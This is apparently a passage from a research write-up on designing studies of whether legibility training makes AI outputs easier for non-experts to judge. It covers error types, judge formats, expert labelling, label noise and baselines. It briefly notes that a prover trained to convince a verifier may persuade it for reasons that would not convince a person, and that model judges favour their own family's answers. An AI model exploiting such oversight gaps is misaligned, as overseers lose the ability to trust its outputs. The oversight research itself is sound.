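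Planted errors are sometimes harder to catch than natural ones, though. Roytburg and colleagues asked a small model, Phi-3-Mini, to find incorrect reasoning of both kinds, and scored it with F1, which combines the share of wrong reasoning it flagged with the share of its flags that were right. Its average score was 0.85 on planted errors and 0.76 on natural ones in competition mathematics, but 0.35 and 0.73 in law-school logic puzzles. The natural errors came from problems that most models failed, so the difficulty of the questions differed too, and F1 also depends on how much of the reasoning being checked is wrong. Researchers can't assume that a result on planted errors is too high or too low by a fixed amount.

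The more basic objection to planted errors is that a test of legibility training is meant to measure whether readers can see the trained model's own mistakes. The training could not have made a mistake more visible if another program inserted it afterward. Planted errors are a useful supplement because their labels are known, but the main result should come from natural errors wherever experts can agree on them.

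### Research as a candidate task

Strong models still have trouble with research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits for experiments and access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

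The agents' mistakes are promising material for a test of legibility. The agents did the engineering without help but drew large conclusions from small experiments. In one paper, an agent tried several signals for detecting a change in a model's data, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal would help. The reviewer called this "proof by example". A reader with little technical knowledge could notice that leap if the paper stated it plainly, but a specialist would have to judge whether the signals were sensible ones to try. Both reviewers also complained that the writing was dense and hard to follow, and Kirgis and colleagues had to ask the agents for more accessible versions.

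The original authors are unusually well placed to label the work because they spent months on the same questions. Ordinary peer review would be a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the original authors knew that an AI had written the papers they were reviewing, and they may have preferred their own approach. Each review also took days, which is partly why there were only two reviews.

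A test using only the two rejected papers can't measure anyone's judgement, because a judge who rejected everything would agree with the experts both times. Balanced accuracy is also undefined without any acceptable outputs. Kirgis and colleagues had the same problem with the agents' automated self-reviews, which never accepted a draft. They could not tell whether the agents recognised poor work or would have rejected any draft. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. A lay judge could reject them for these surface defects and score as well as someone who had understood their deeper flaws.

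Adding good human-written papers would supply acceptable outputs, but judges might then learn to tell human writing from machine writing. Stronger models may eventually solve the problem, and the team plans further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures as the original.

Smaller units of research look more practical. A model could write a one-page design for an experiment, and experts could judge whether the experiment would support its intended claim. The descriptions in *Tampered ML* are about the right length, and people with graduate training could usually reach a definite judgment on them. Ebadian and colleagues did not test how often models make design errors when they write the designs themselves, so a pilot would have to measure that.

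### What the judge accepts or rejects

An open-ended output usually mixes sound and unsound statements. The page about the painkiller might describe both drugs correctly and still recommend a dangerous dose. Researchers therefore have to decide what each verdict applies to.

**One overall verdict** is closest to the decision the reader of the page faces, and it directly gives the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect outputs. It needs a clear standard, such as whether a clinician would let the patient follow the advice unchanged. But a judge may spend twenty minutes reading to give a single accept or reject, which doesn't show what persuaded them.

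**Choosing between two outputs** is easier than judging one alone, so pairwise results overstate how well a judge would do on single outputs. Ebadian and colleagues had models pick the sounder of two research designs, and also had them rate each design alone on a scale from 0 to 100. Every model was less accurate with separate ratings, by 4 to 19 percentage points, and the best reached only 68.8 percent. Success in one format only weakly predicted success on the same item in the other. The order of presentation also affected the choices. Opus 4.6 picked the sound design in about 66 percent of single comparisons but chose it in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs. Outside experiments, people rarely see a flawed answer beside a matching sound one. Pairwise tests also can't measure a false acceptance rate, because the judge must always pick one of the two.

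A rubric breaks a good answer into a list of requirements. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, ran a sandwiching experiment in which users without software expertise, mostly simulated by a language model, helped AI systems write specifications for websites. With GPT-5, the share of requirements that the specifications met rose from 0.48 when a coding tool worked alone to 0.67 when the system took the user through a structured series of small choices. Zhou and colleagues could write their rubrics because each specification had a real website as its target. Many open-ended questions have no such target, so experts would first have to agree on the requirements. Only experts should see the rubric, because it would give non-experts expert knowledge of what a good answer should contain.

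**A verdict on each claim** produces much more data. A rejected research paper may contain dozens of claims, many of them true, so judges can no longer succeed by rejecting everything. However, judges can get most claims right and still miss the one that matters, and these verdicts don't cover omitted warnings. Claims from the same output are also correlated, so 200 claims from ten papers provide much less information than 200 separate answers. The overall verdict is therefore the better main measure, with verdicts on selected claims to show where the judges went wrong.

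### Judges without time and judges without knowledge

The contractors who checked school mathematics for Kirchner and colleagues were short of time. Given ten minutes, most of them could probably have checked any solution in the test. The man reading about his mother's painkiller could study the page all evening and still not know whether the two drugs interact, because he lacks the expertise. Zhou and colleagues describe both problems among people who use AI to build software, who may lack the expertise to check its work or be unable to spare the effort.

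Legible writing would have to help these readers in different ways. A hurried reader benefits from short steps in a sensible order that show every intermediate number. A reader who doesn't know the subject needs definitions, and needs to know which fact the recommendation depends on and where to check it. An answer can work well for a hurried reader but badly for one who lacks this knowledge, so the results with contractors who had 45 seconds are weak evidence about lay readers of medical advice, even apart from the difference in subject.

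Researchers can test whether judges are limited mainly by time or by knowledge by varying how long they get. If judges score 65 percent with one minute per output and 92 percent with fifteen, they mostly lacked time. If they score 58 and 61 percent, they mostly lacked knowledge, and the main study can use the longer limit without losing the gap between judges and experts. Asking judges whether they know the subject isn't enough to establish that they don't, as the NYU judge who traced the code by hand shows. A short test of the subject at recruitment would be safer.

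Web access may change the task less than one would expect. The NYU judges averaged between 0.8 and 2.3 searches per session, depending on the pilot and format. Their queries were often poor, and several were just a variable name from the code, which no search engine could explain. Non-experts often don't know what to look up. A reader of the write-up suggested that judges could ask the models what to search for. A legible answer might include that information unprompted, so researchers should record what judges search for and give them the same web access under every condition.

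### What might carry over from mathematics

Legibility training may teach a model to write out explicit steps and define its terms. These habits could help readers notice when two paragraphs of medical advice contradict each other, or when a recommendation doesn't follow from the stated risks. They help less with a false claim about a drug, because readers can't check it from the text alone. School problems include every fact needed to solve them, so the training never rewarded a prover for pointing readers to outside evidence.

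Some evidence suggests that training on checked reasoning has effects beyond the original problems. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model on grade-school math solutions whose reasoning had passed automated checks, and the model's accuracy on harder competition problems rose from 45.5 to 51.2 percent. The gains were smaller in geometry and combinatorics, where arithmetic checks reveal less. The result concerns accuracy within mathematics, and nobody measured whether the solutions became easier to judge.

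The most relevant comparison across subjects comes from Roytburg and colleagues, who collected roughly 85,000 reasoning traces from 12 models on competition mathematics, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They measured how well weaker models can finish a task from part of a trace, which they call transfer utility, by averaging the weaker models' accuracy over many cut-off points. A high score means a weaker model can use the reasoning throughout the trace, not only once the answer appears.

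The team then asked whether models with high transfer utility also produced traces that small models could verify. The table shows the rank correlations between transfer utility and Phi-3-Mini's F1 score as the verifier.

| Subject | Type of error | Correlation | Correlation with trace length held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Planted | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Natural | 0.81 | 0.58 |
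| Logic | Planted | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Logic | Natural | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Science | Planted | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Science | Natural | −0.71 | −0.44 |

With so few models, only the result for planted errors in mathematics is statistically clear once length is held constant. The decline from mathematics to science is still notable, because the models ranked similarly on transfer utility in all three subjects (average correlation 0.81). Models whose reasoning was easy for a weak reader to continue in mathematics tended to produce reasoning that was also easy to continue in science, but in science this no longer helped the verifier catch errors. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to the small models' lack of scientific knowledge.

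If legibility training behaves the same way, the style it teaches could transfer to medicine without the benefit. This is conjecture, because none of the 12 models had legibility training and no people took part. People can also consult a reference work, which the small models could not. A study could test the explanation directly with two held-out domains. In one, the text would contain most of the evidence, as with questions about a contract that the judge can read in full. In the other, such as drug interactions, the evidence would be outside the text. A gain in only the first domain would suggest that missing facts were the obstacle.

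### When language models can stand in for people

Model judges cost far less than people and can work through thousands of outputs in hours. Whether they can replace people depends on which human limitation they have to imitate. Researchers can mimic haste by restricting how much a model reads or how long it reasons, but ignorance is harder to mimic. The NYU researchers needed a judge that behaved like an intelligent person who knew nothing about programming. They considered an automated judge, but saw that a model good enough to judge well would probably know the answers.

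A small model lacks knowledge, but it often reads badly too. Elasky and colleagues used weaker models to judge stronger ones and gave some of these judges a critic's objections. The least capable judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. A careful lay reader might avoid both problems. More capable models have biases that people may not share. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes preferred a flawed research design because it was more detailed, or because it disclosed the procedure that made it flawed.

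Zhou and colleagues gave their model an easier imitation task. Its simulated users had to express wishes that the researchers had written into the prompt, so the model did not have to behave as if it lacked knowledge it had. The team compared the simulation with real users' interactions.

Model judges are most useful before the main study, when researchers need to discard trivial questions or test the instructions. To use them for the main result, researchers would first have to show, on a sample of the same outputs, that model judges accept correct answers at a rate similar to lay judges, and that the same holds for incorrect answers. They would need to do this separately for the legibility-trained and the correctness-trained model, because the result depends on the difference between the two. The least suitable judge is a model from the same family as the training verifier. Training rewarded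 the prover for convincing that verifier, so a close relative might accept the prover's answers for reasons that would not persuade a person.

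## Setting the expert reference labels

Experts provide the labels used to score judges on open-ended work, and mistakes in those labels can hide a real benefit of legibility training or make one appear where there is none.

### Defining "correct" and choosing the experts

Experts need a shared definition of a correct answer before they start labelling, because those who apply different standards will disagree even when they know the same facts. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) provides a definition that a test of legibility training could adapt. Ten physicians labelled five language models' short answers to medical exam-style questions. A correct answer had to be medically accurate, sufficiently complete and free of false statements. Answers too vague to judge counted as incorrect. Physicians could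 abstain if they lacked the expertise, so they did not have to guess. The median physician abstained on 2.7 percent of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7 percent of answers to the hardest.

For medical advice, the definition should also name the guidelines that apply. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of AI-written solutions with expert annotations, doctors who mostly worked in Britain answered 319 difficult questions from American medical exams. On 97 questions, neither of the two assigned doctors chose the official answer. The team could not tell whether the doctors were wrong, the answer key was wrong, or British practice differed from American.

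The question has to contain the facts that experts need. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 28.0 percent of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4 percent when there was real medical uncertainty, and 13.2 percent when nothing was uncertain. A question about the painkiller should therefore give the mother's age, her doses and how well her kidneys work. This would help only modestly, since the type of uncertainty explained about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement.

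*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, offers a reasonable model for recruiting experts. It required at least four years of professional experience, an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Screening out unusually strict or lenient experts probably adds little. In HealthBench, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Assigning more experts to each output should help more. If three experts are each right 87 percent of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 95 percent of the time.

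### Labelling independently and without knowing the model

Each expert should record a label before hearing anyone else's. The physicians in the German study worked without discussion, though they could see a reference answer from the flashcard each question was based on. Open-ended questions often have no reference answer, so experts can instead write down what a sound response must contain before they read any output.

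The experts also must not know which model wrote an output. An expert who knows that a page came from the model trained to be checkable might read it more charitably, or look harder for mistakes to avoid being fooled. FindTheFlaws has a small example of how information about a model may affect experts' judgments. Partway through the medical labelling, the researchers told the doctors that the model did badly on these questions. One doctor's agreement with the model then fell from 69.1 to 57.6 percent, while that doctor's agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6 to 57.6 percent. The other doctors' agreement barely changed. The questions before and after the announcement were different, so this is weak evidence.

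Removing the model's name may not be enough to blind the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues removed it from filenames but warned that graders might still recognise a model by its style, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Legibility training changes style, so the problem may be worse when testing legibility-trained models. Researchers can check by asking the experts to guess which model wrote each output. If the experts guess better than chance, the blinding has failed.

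Experts should label the underlying answer and ignore its presentation. The GDPval graders also considered structure, style and format, which makes sense for judging a report that a client will receive. In that evaluation, GPT-5 was strong on accuracy but lost comparisons mainly because of formatting errors. In a test of legibility, rewarding presentation would make the labels circular, because clear writing would make an output more likely both to be labeled correct and to be accepted by judges.

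Someone outside the panel can reduce this problem by turning each output into a plain list of its recommendation, supporting claims and warnings. The experts label the list, checking the claims against outside sources. Another expert compares the list with the original to make sure the rewriting hasn't removed or repaired a mistake.

Clear writing can also change a verdict by helping experts find errors. They might notice a wrong dose in a legible answer but miss it in a dense answer from the correctness-trained model. The dense answer would then be labeled "correct", and lay judges who missed the same error would be scored as accurate for accepting the answer. This could hide a benefit of legibility training. To measure the effect, researchers can give a second panel the original versions of some outputs and count, for each model, how often the panel's verdicts differ from those on the lists.

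### How often experts agree

Raw agreement is hard to interpret when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *o* with the agreement *c* expected by chance:

κ = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of reviewers agreed on 93.7 percent of the grading criteria they checked, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was close to zero. Another physician had already vetted the criteria, and when two reviewers agreed, it was almost always that a criterion had no problem. Two reviewers who each approved 97 percent of criteria at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. Experts judging a medical model that is usually right could also show high agreement with a kappa near zero, so researchers should also report how often two experts agree that an output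 is wrong.

The table shows agreement in three benchmarks. Its last column assumes that each question has a true answer and that all experts are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes. If each expert is right with probability *q*, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

| Benchmark | What experts judged | Agreement between experts | Implied accuracy of one expert |
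|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether an answer meets a criterion | 77.5% | 87% |
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 70.8% | 82% |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a short clinical answer is correct | 84.1% | 91% |

The last column also gives a rough ceiling on measured accuracy when each label comes from one expert. A judge who was always right would match a GDPval grader only about 82 percent of the time. The true ceiling could be lower, because experts who make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

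These figures are not strictly comparable. The HealthBench figure is the share of cases in which all the physicians agreed, and 94 percent of cases had exactly two physicians. The original HealthBench paper, as cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, reports physician agreement of between 55 and 75 percent, probably on a measure that gives more weight to the less common verdict. Since 77 percent of HealthBench verdicts were favourable, chance would produce about 65 percent agreement, so the share of cases with full agreement implies a kappa of roughly 0.36, while Philipp and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61. In GDPval, two graders count as half in agreement when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

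Experts tend to disagree more on some outputs than on others. The HealthBench physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and bad answers and split on borderline ones. In the German study, each physician matched the majority of the other nine 88.3 percent of the time on average. This is somewhat below the 91 percent in the table, as one would expect if some answers were much more contentious than others.

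Agreement may also fall as models improve. GDPval graders agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from a human professional's. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians ranked versions of AI-written clinical notes. The median correlation between two clinicians' rankings (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.47 to 0.57 in the first four experiments to 0.38 to 0.43 in the last three, by which time most notes scored near the maximum. A tau of 0.4 means that two clinicians put about 70 percent of pairs in the same order. A panel large enough to label a weak model's work reliably may therefore be too small for a stronger model's.

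### Settling disputes and freezing the labels

For most of their questions, Philipp and colleagues assigned two physicians to each answer and called in a third when the two reached no majority. This happened for 2,770 of 18,000 answers, or about 15 percent. The third physician settled 2,537 of them. In the end, 2 percent of all answers had no label.

When two experts disagree about a fact, a specialist may be better placed to settle it than a third expert with an equal vote. In the programming part of FindTheFlaws, 32 of 648 problems went to a university lecturer in computer science because two programmers had disagreed with each other or with the original label. Discussion can also help if one expert has overlooked something. But a confident colleague can talk another out of a correct view, so researchers should keep the labels each expert gave before the discussion. They should also report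 how many outputs remain disputed, since dropping them all makes the test easier.

The researchers then freeze the definition and the labels before testing any judge. *JHealthBench-L* departed from this order to save clinicians' time. Its clinicians reviewed the grading criteria and graded model answers in the same session, so the labels did not come from an independent panel working with finished criteria.

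Rechecking labels only where a judge disagrees with them can inflate the judges' score. If a judge rejects an output labelled "correct" and a researcher finds that the judge was right, correcting the label raises the score. But cases where the judge and the label are both wrong are never rechecked, because the two agree. A fair recheck uses new experts and a random sample of all outputs, without showing the experts the judges' verdicts. The researchers can then report results with both the original and the corrected labels.

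### The experts whom judges are compared with

The reference panel should have ample time, outside sources and several members, because its job is to get as close to the truth as possible. Measuring expert accuracy, the *B*<sub>E</sub> of the hypothesis, requires a separate group of experts who each work alone, read the same output as the non-experts, and have the same time limit and tools. Comparing a layperson who has ten minutes with a committee that has an afternoon would mix up the effects of knowledge, time and teamwork. An error in *B*<sub>E</sub> also changes the gap closed, since *B*<sub>E</sub> is part of its denominator.

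A single expert can be a weak standard. In the medical part of FindTheFlaws, the baseline clinician accepted 92 percent of the model's correct answers but also 56 percent of its incorrect ones, a balanced accuracy of 68 percent. The questions were hard, because the researchers had chosen ones that the model mostly got wrong. The doctors who labelled the set had internet access and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, but individually they matched the official answers only 51 to 59 percent of the time. Non-experts who scored 65 percent on such a set would look almost as good as the clinician, but mainly because the clinician did so badly.

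Newer models make this problem worse. In a later version of the study, Recchia and colleagues (2026) report that the best model reached an F1 score of 0.94 at telling sound medical answers from flawed ones, compared with 0.55 for the clinician. They note that a panel of clinicians might have done better. If even a well-equipped panel can't outperform the model, the task is no longer suitable for sandwiching.

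### What random label errors do to the scores

Let *A* be the judges' true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the label errors are random, a judge scores a point when both judge and label are right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = *A* × (1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*) × *e*

Suppose the judges are right about 72 percent of the legibility-trained model's outputs and 65 percent of the correctness-trained model's. If 10 percent of the reference labels are wrong, the measured accuracies are 67.6 and 62 percent, and the gain falls from 7 points to 5.6. In general, a label error rate of *e* multiplies the gain by 1 − 2*e*. Detecting the smaller gain here with the same reliability takes about 56 percent more verdicts.

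Random label error affects balanced accuracy the same way when half the outputs are correct, but has a larger effect when most are. It multiplies a gain in balanced accuracy by *r* + *s* − 1, where *r* is the share of "correct" labels that are right and *s* is the share of "incorrect" labels that are right. If 80 percent of outputs are correct and experts mislabel 10 percent at random, *r* is 97 percent but *s* is only 69 percent, because many of the outputs labelled "incorrect" are actually correct. A true 7-point gain then appears as 4.7 points, or as 2.2 points if 95 percent of outputs are correct.

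Random label errors can also produce a false gain when the two models differ in accuracy. Suppose judges have a true balanced accuracy of 70 percent on both models, but the legibility-trained model is right 60 percent of the time and the correctness-trained model 80 percent. If 10 percent of the labels are wrong for each model, the judges' measured balanced accuracy is 65.8 percent on the first and 63.3 percent on the second. Legibility training would appear to improve judges' accuracy by 2.5 points when it had no effect. Showing judges equal numbers of outputs labelled "correct" and "incorrect" doesn't solve this, because the researchers would be using the faulty labels to choose the outputs. It would be better to have a more thorough panel recheck a random sample of each label from each model, estimate *r* and *s* separately, and correct the scores.

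### Errors that experts share with the model

That correction assumes that the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the judges', which might not be true. An expert and a model may both have learned the same outdated rule about doses, and a clear explanation of that rule could easily convince a non-expert judge. All three would then be wrong, but the judge's verdict would be scored as correct because it matched the expert's label.

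An example shows how much this can matter. A model writes 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. Judges accept 80 of the correct ones and 50 of the incorrect ones, so their true balanced accuracy is 65 percent. The experts label every correct output as correct, but in the last two rows of the table they also label 20 of the incorrect outputs as correct.

| Experts' mistakes | Judges accept, of those labelled "correct" | Judges accept, of those labelled "incorrect" | Measured balanced accuracy |
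|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 65.0% |
| 20 outputs, of which judges accept 10 | 90 of 120 | 40 of 80 | 62.5% |
| 20 outputs, of which judges accept all 20 | 100 of 120 | 30 of 80 | 72.9% |

If the first row describes the correctness-trained model and the last row describes the legibility-trained one, the study reports a gain of almost 8 points, even though judges are no better at recognising the legibility-trained model's errors. The gain appears because the experts, too, were fooled by that model's convincing mistakes.

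Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a diagnostic test against an imperfect reference. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that errors unrelated to the reference's errors commonly make a test look worse than it is, while strongly related errors make it look better. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80 percent of infections appears to detect 96 percent because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference.

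Comparing two tests cancels some of this bias, but not always. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference in accuracy was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly related to the reference's errors and the other test's were unrelated. Legibility training could create this situation if clear prose led experts and laypeople to make the same mistakes, while dense prose led them to make different ones. Statistical correction may not fix the result afterwards, since all the correction methods in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the test and the reference shared errors.

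Reference labels are therefore better when experts have evidence from outside the output. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* distinguishes a reference's accuracy from its independence. Even a very skilled dentist's label depends on the X-ray, which the AI also reads. Likewise, an expert who judges medical advice only by reading it depends on the same text as the lay judge. Looking up the drug interaction in a current drug reference, preferably before reading the output, makes the expert's label more independent. If the output proposes an experiment, running it may provide the best evidence.

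Language models can label outputs at lower cost than experts, and some agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded average physician agreement in five of HealthBench's seven themes. In the German study, Gemini 3 Flash matched the physicians' consensus 87.8 percent of the time, close to the 88.3 percent for a held-out physician. But four of the five models in that study rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families rated the same answers. A labelling model from the same family as the model under test could therefore introduce the shared errors that expert labels are meant to avoid. It would be safer to use models to flag outputs for further expert review than to have them set the labels.

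### Labels that locate the flaw

A judge can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. The man reading about his mother's painkiller might reject the page because it mentions a stomach medicine she doesn't take, without noticing that the recommended dose is dangerous. His rejection counts as correct under balanced accuracy, but judging this way could also lead him to reject sound advice or miss the next bad dose.

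The five datasets in FindTheFlaws help researchers detect this because their labels describe what is wrong as well as whether something is wrong.

| Dataset | Material | Information about the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | Doctors' descriptions of the errors |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct and deliberately flawed solutions to graduate science questions | Number of the first wrong step |
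| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and altered solutions, mostly in mathematics and science | The altered step and an explanation |
| Python650 | Arguments that a program is right or wrong | Programmers' criticisms of the argument |
| CELS | Arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language | A verdict and comments on each sentence |

Identifying the flaw is often much harder than reaching the right verdict. On the arguments about Python programs, the expert baseline for verdicts was 92 percent, but the experts' explanations matched the reference in only 60 percent of the flawed cases. When an argument reached the right conclusion through faulty reasoning, 26 percent matched. For the medical answers, 34 percent matched. These match rates probably understate what the experts understood, because a language model did the matching and an expert could have found a real flaw that the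 reference did not mention.

Experts also disagree about where flaws are. About 20 percent of the 2,383 sentences in the surgical arguments in CELS drew an objection from only one of two reviewers. Recchia and colleagues labelled these sentences "ambiguous" and excluded them from scoring.

In a test of legibility training, experts should list every flaw serious enough to make an output incorrect, including omissions, which have no location in the text. After giving a verdict, each judge writes down the main reason for it, and graders who don't know which model wrote the output compare that reason with the experts' list. Suppose judges reject 70 of 100 incorrect outputs from each model. If they name a real flaw in 30 of the correctness-trained model's outputs and 55 of the legibility-trained model's, the training has improved their understanding even though the false acceptance rate is unchanged.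 If rejections rise but correct reasons don't, the judges may be relying on a feature of the writing that happens to accompany errors and could disappear if the model's style changes.

### Tasks that no single expert covers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* offers a way to measure a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions where each of the *K* possible answers belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that field. A cardiologist, for instance, might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

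Each "no" rules out one wrong option at random. A model that has chosen a wrong answer will therefore have chosen the ruled-out option in one of every *K* − 1 cases on average. If *h* is the share of these questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option, then:

estimated accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *h*

With four options and *h* at 10 percent, the model is wrong about 30 percent of the time. This estimate doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

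Rule-outs require a larger sample than ordinary labels. To match the precision of 100 ordinary labels, researchers need 100 × (1 + (*K* − 2) / accuracy) rule-outs, where *K* is the number of options. This is about 386 with four options and 70 percent accuracy, but 7,100 with 16 options and 20 percent accuracy. The team tested the method with labels simulated from answer keys, so no specialists took part. On medical abstracts, rule-outs put a model's accuracy at 68.8 percent, close to the 70.4 percent from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, rule-outs gave an estimate of 10.8 percent, with a standard deviation of about 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19.4 percent.

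The method estimates an average and doesn't label each output. Researchers could still use it to score judges by applying the formula separately to accepted and rejected outputs. Suppose judges accept 70 of 100 outputs, and an estimated 80 percent of the accepted outputs and 40 percent of the rejected ones are correct. The judges then accepted 56 of 68 correct outputs (82 percent) and 14 of 32 incorrect ones (44 percent). This extends the published method, and splitting the outputs into two groups would make the estimates noisier.

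The paper acknowledges as a limit that open-ended answers have no fixed list of options, but it suggests that some problems can still be divided, as when engineers each confirm that a bug doesn't come from their own component. Medical advice can be divided in a similar way. A pharmacist can reject the page about the painkiller because of its dose, and a kidney specialist can reject it because of a claim about kidney function. Either objection is enough to label the page "incorrect", but the absence of objections doesn't prove that it is correct, because the danger may come from a combination that neither specialist considered. Pages that pass every specialist therefore need a joint review before they can count as correct. Without one, researchers can measure how often judges accept answers known to be wrong, but not how often they accept correct ones.

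## Choosing the baselines

Suppose non-experts judge the legibility-trained model's medical answers with a balanced accuracy of 72 percent, measured against labels the researchers have good reason to trust. That figure alone doesn't show that the training helped, because the judges may have known some medicine already, or a one-line instruction to write clearly might have worked just as well. Each baseline in the table tests a different alternative explanation.

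| Baseline | What the judges see | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | The question and a proposed recommendation, with no sign that a model chose it | Judges already knew the answers |
| Judges with web search | The same, plus access to the web | Searching did the work, not the model's text |
| Bare answer | The model's recommendation without its explanation | Knowing what the model recommends was enough |
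| Starting model | A full answer from the model before either kind of training | The answers were just as easy to judge before training |
| Correctness-trained model | A full answer from a model rewarded only for being right | Any further training would have helped |
| Prompted model | A full answer from the correctness-trained model, told to explain clearly | A good instruction does the same job |
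| Matched text | Answers from both models with the same length and layout | The page was merely shorter or tidier |
| The model's own accuracy | Nothing, because researchers count every answer as accepted | People would do as well by trusting the model |
| Open consultancy | The model's case for the answer it prefers | Ordinary advocacy helps as much |

Judges who work alone read almost the same words as judges who see the bare answer, but they don't know that a capable model chose the recommendation. If knowing this makes judges more trusting, they will accept more correct answers and more incorrect ones, so their balanced accuracy may not change.

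Web search alone can be a strong baseline. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had ten people research hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban without help from a model. The ten averaged 73 percent, about the same as people who also read GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but if judges have web access and there is no search-only baseline, researchers could credit the model's text with what the judges found elsewhere.

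Comparisons with the starting model and with the correctness-trained model measure different effects. In the mathematics test by Kirchner and colleagues, legibility training made solutions no easier to judge than they had been at the start, so a gain over the correctness-trained model could mean only that legibility training avoided making solutions harder to judge, as correctness training had. Correctness training may not have that effect in medicine, because a model that has learned to write cramped arithmetic might still write ordinary prose about drugs. Only a gain over the starting model would show that legibility training made medical answers easier to judge than before.

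Prompting is the easiest alternative to legibility training, so researchers should use a strong prompt as a baseline. The prompt should ask for the habits that the training is supposed to teach, such as defining each term and naming the fact on which the recommendation depends. Researchers can try several versions on practice questions and keep the one that makes pilot judges most accurate. They should give the legibility-trained model the same prompt, because otherwise the comparison will mix the effects of training and prompting.

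Judges may also do better simply because they have less to read. Two studies of debate, the two-sided format from the NYU pilots, tried to control for this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) capped every transcript at 900 words, whether one model argued or two. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave a lone adviser twice as much space per round as each debater, so the total limit per round was the same in both formats. But judges chose when to stop, and debates ended up only 68 percent as long as sessions with one adviser.

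Researchers can sample several answers from each model, pair those of similar length, and convert them all to the same plain layout. Legibility training may help partly by making answers shorter, so the matched comparison shows whether it also helps in other ways. The study should report the unmatched comparison too.

### Holding the answers fixed

Two models usually differ in what they answer as well as in how they explain it. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of being right more often, but a model can still score higher by making more obvious mistakes.

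In the following example, each model answers 100 questions. Judges accept 80 percent of correct answers, 70 percent of subtly wrong answers and 10 percent of crudely wrong ones, whichever model wrote them.

| | Correctness-trained model | Legibility-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80 | 60 |
| Subtly wrong answers | 20 | 20 |
| Crudely wrong answers | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that judges accept | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
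| Balanced accuracy | 55% | 70% |

Non-experts could judge the legibility-trained model's work 15 points more accurately even though its writing makes no error easier to see, because the model has lost some ability and now makes blunders that anyone would notice. This is a realistic danger, since Kirchner and colleagues found a loss of accuracy in mathematics. To avoid it, researchers have to compare different presentations of the same answers.

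One way is to ask both models the same questions and keep those where their answers agree. If the models agree on 300 of 500 questions and are wrong on 60 of those, judges can read 240 correct and 60 incorrect answers, each in two versions. Each judge sees only one version of any answer. The two versions must share any mistake as well as the recommendation, because two pages can recommend the same painkiller when only one of them gives a dangerous dose. Researchers can compare the versions using the plain lists of claims that the experts labelled. However, mistakes that both models make may be unusually hard to spot, so the result may not hold for all of a model's mistakes.

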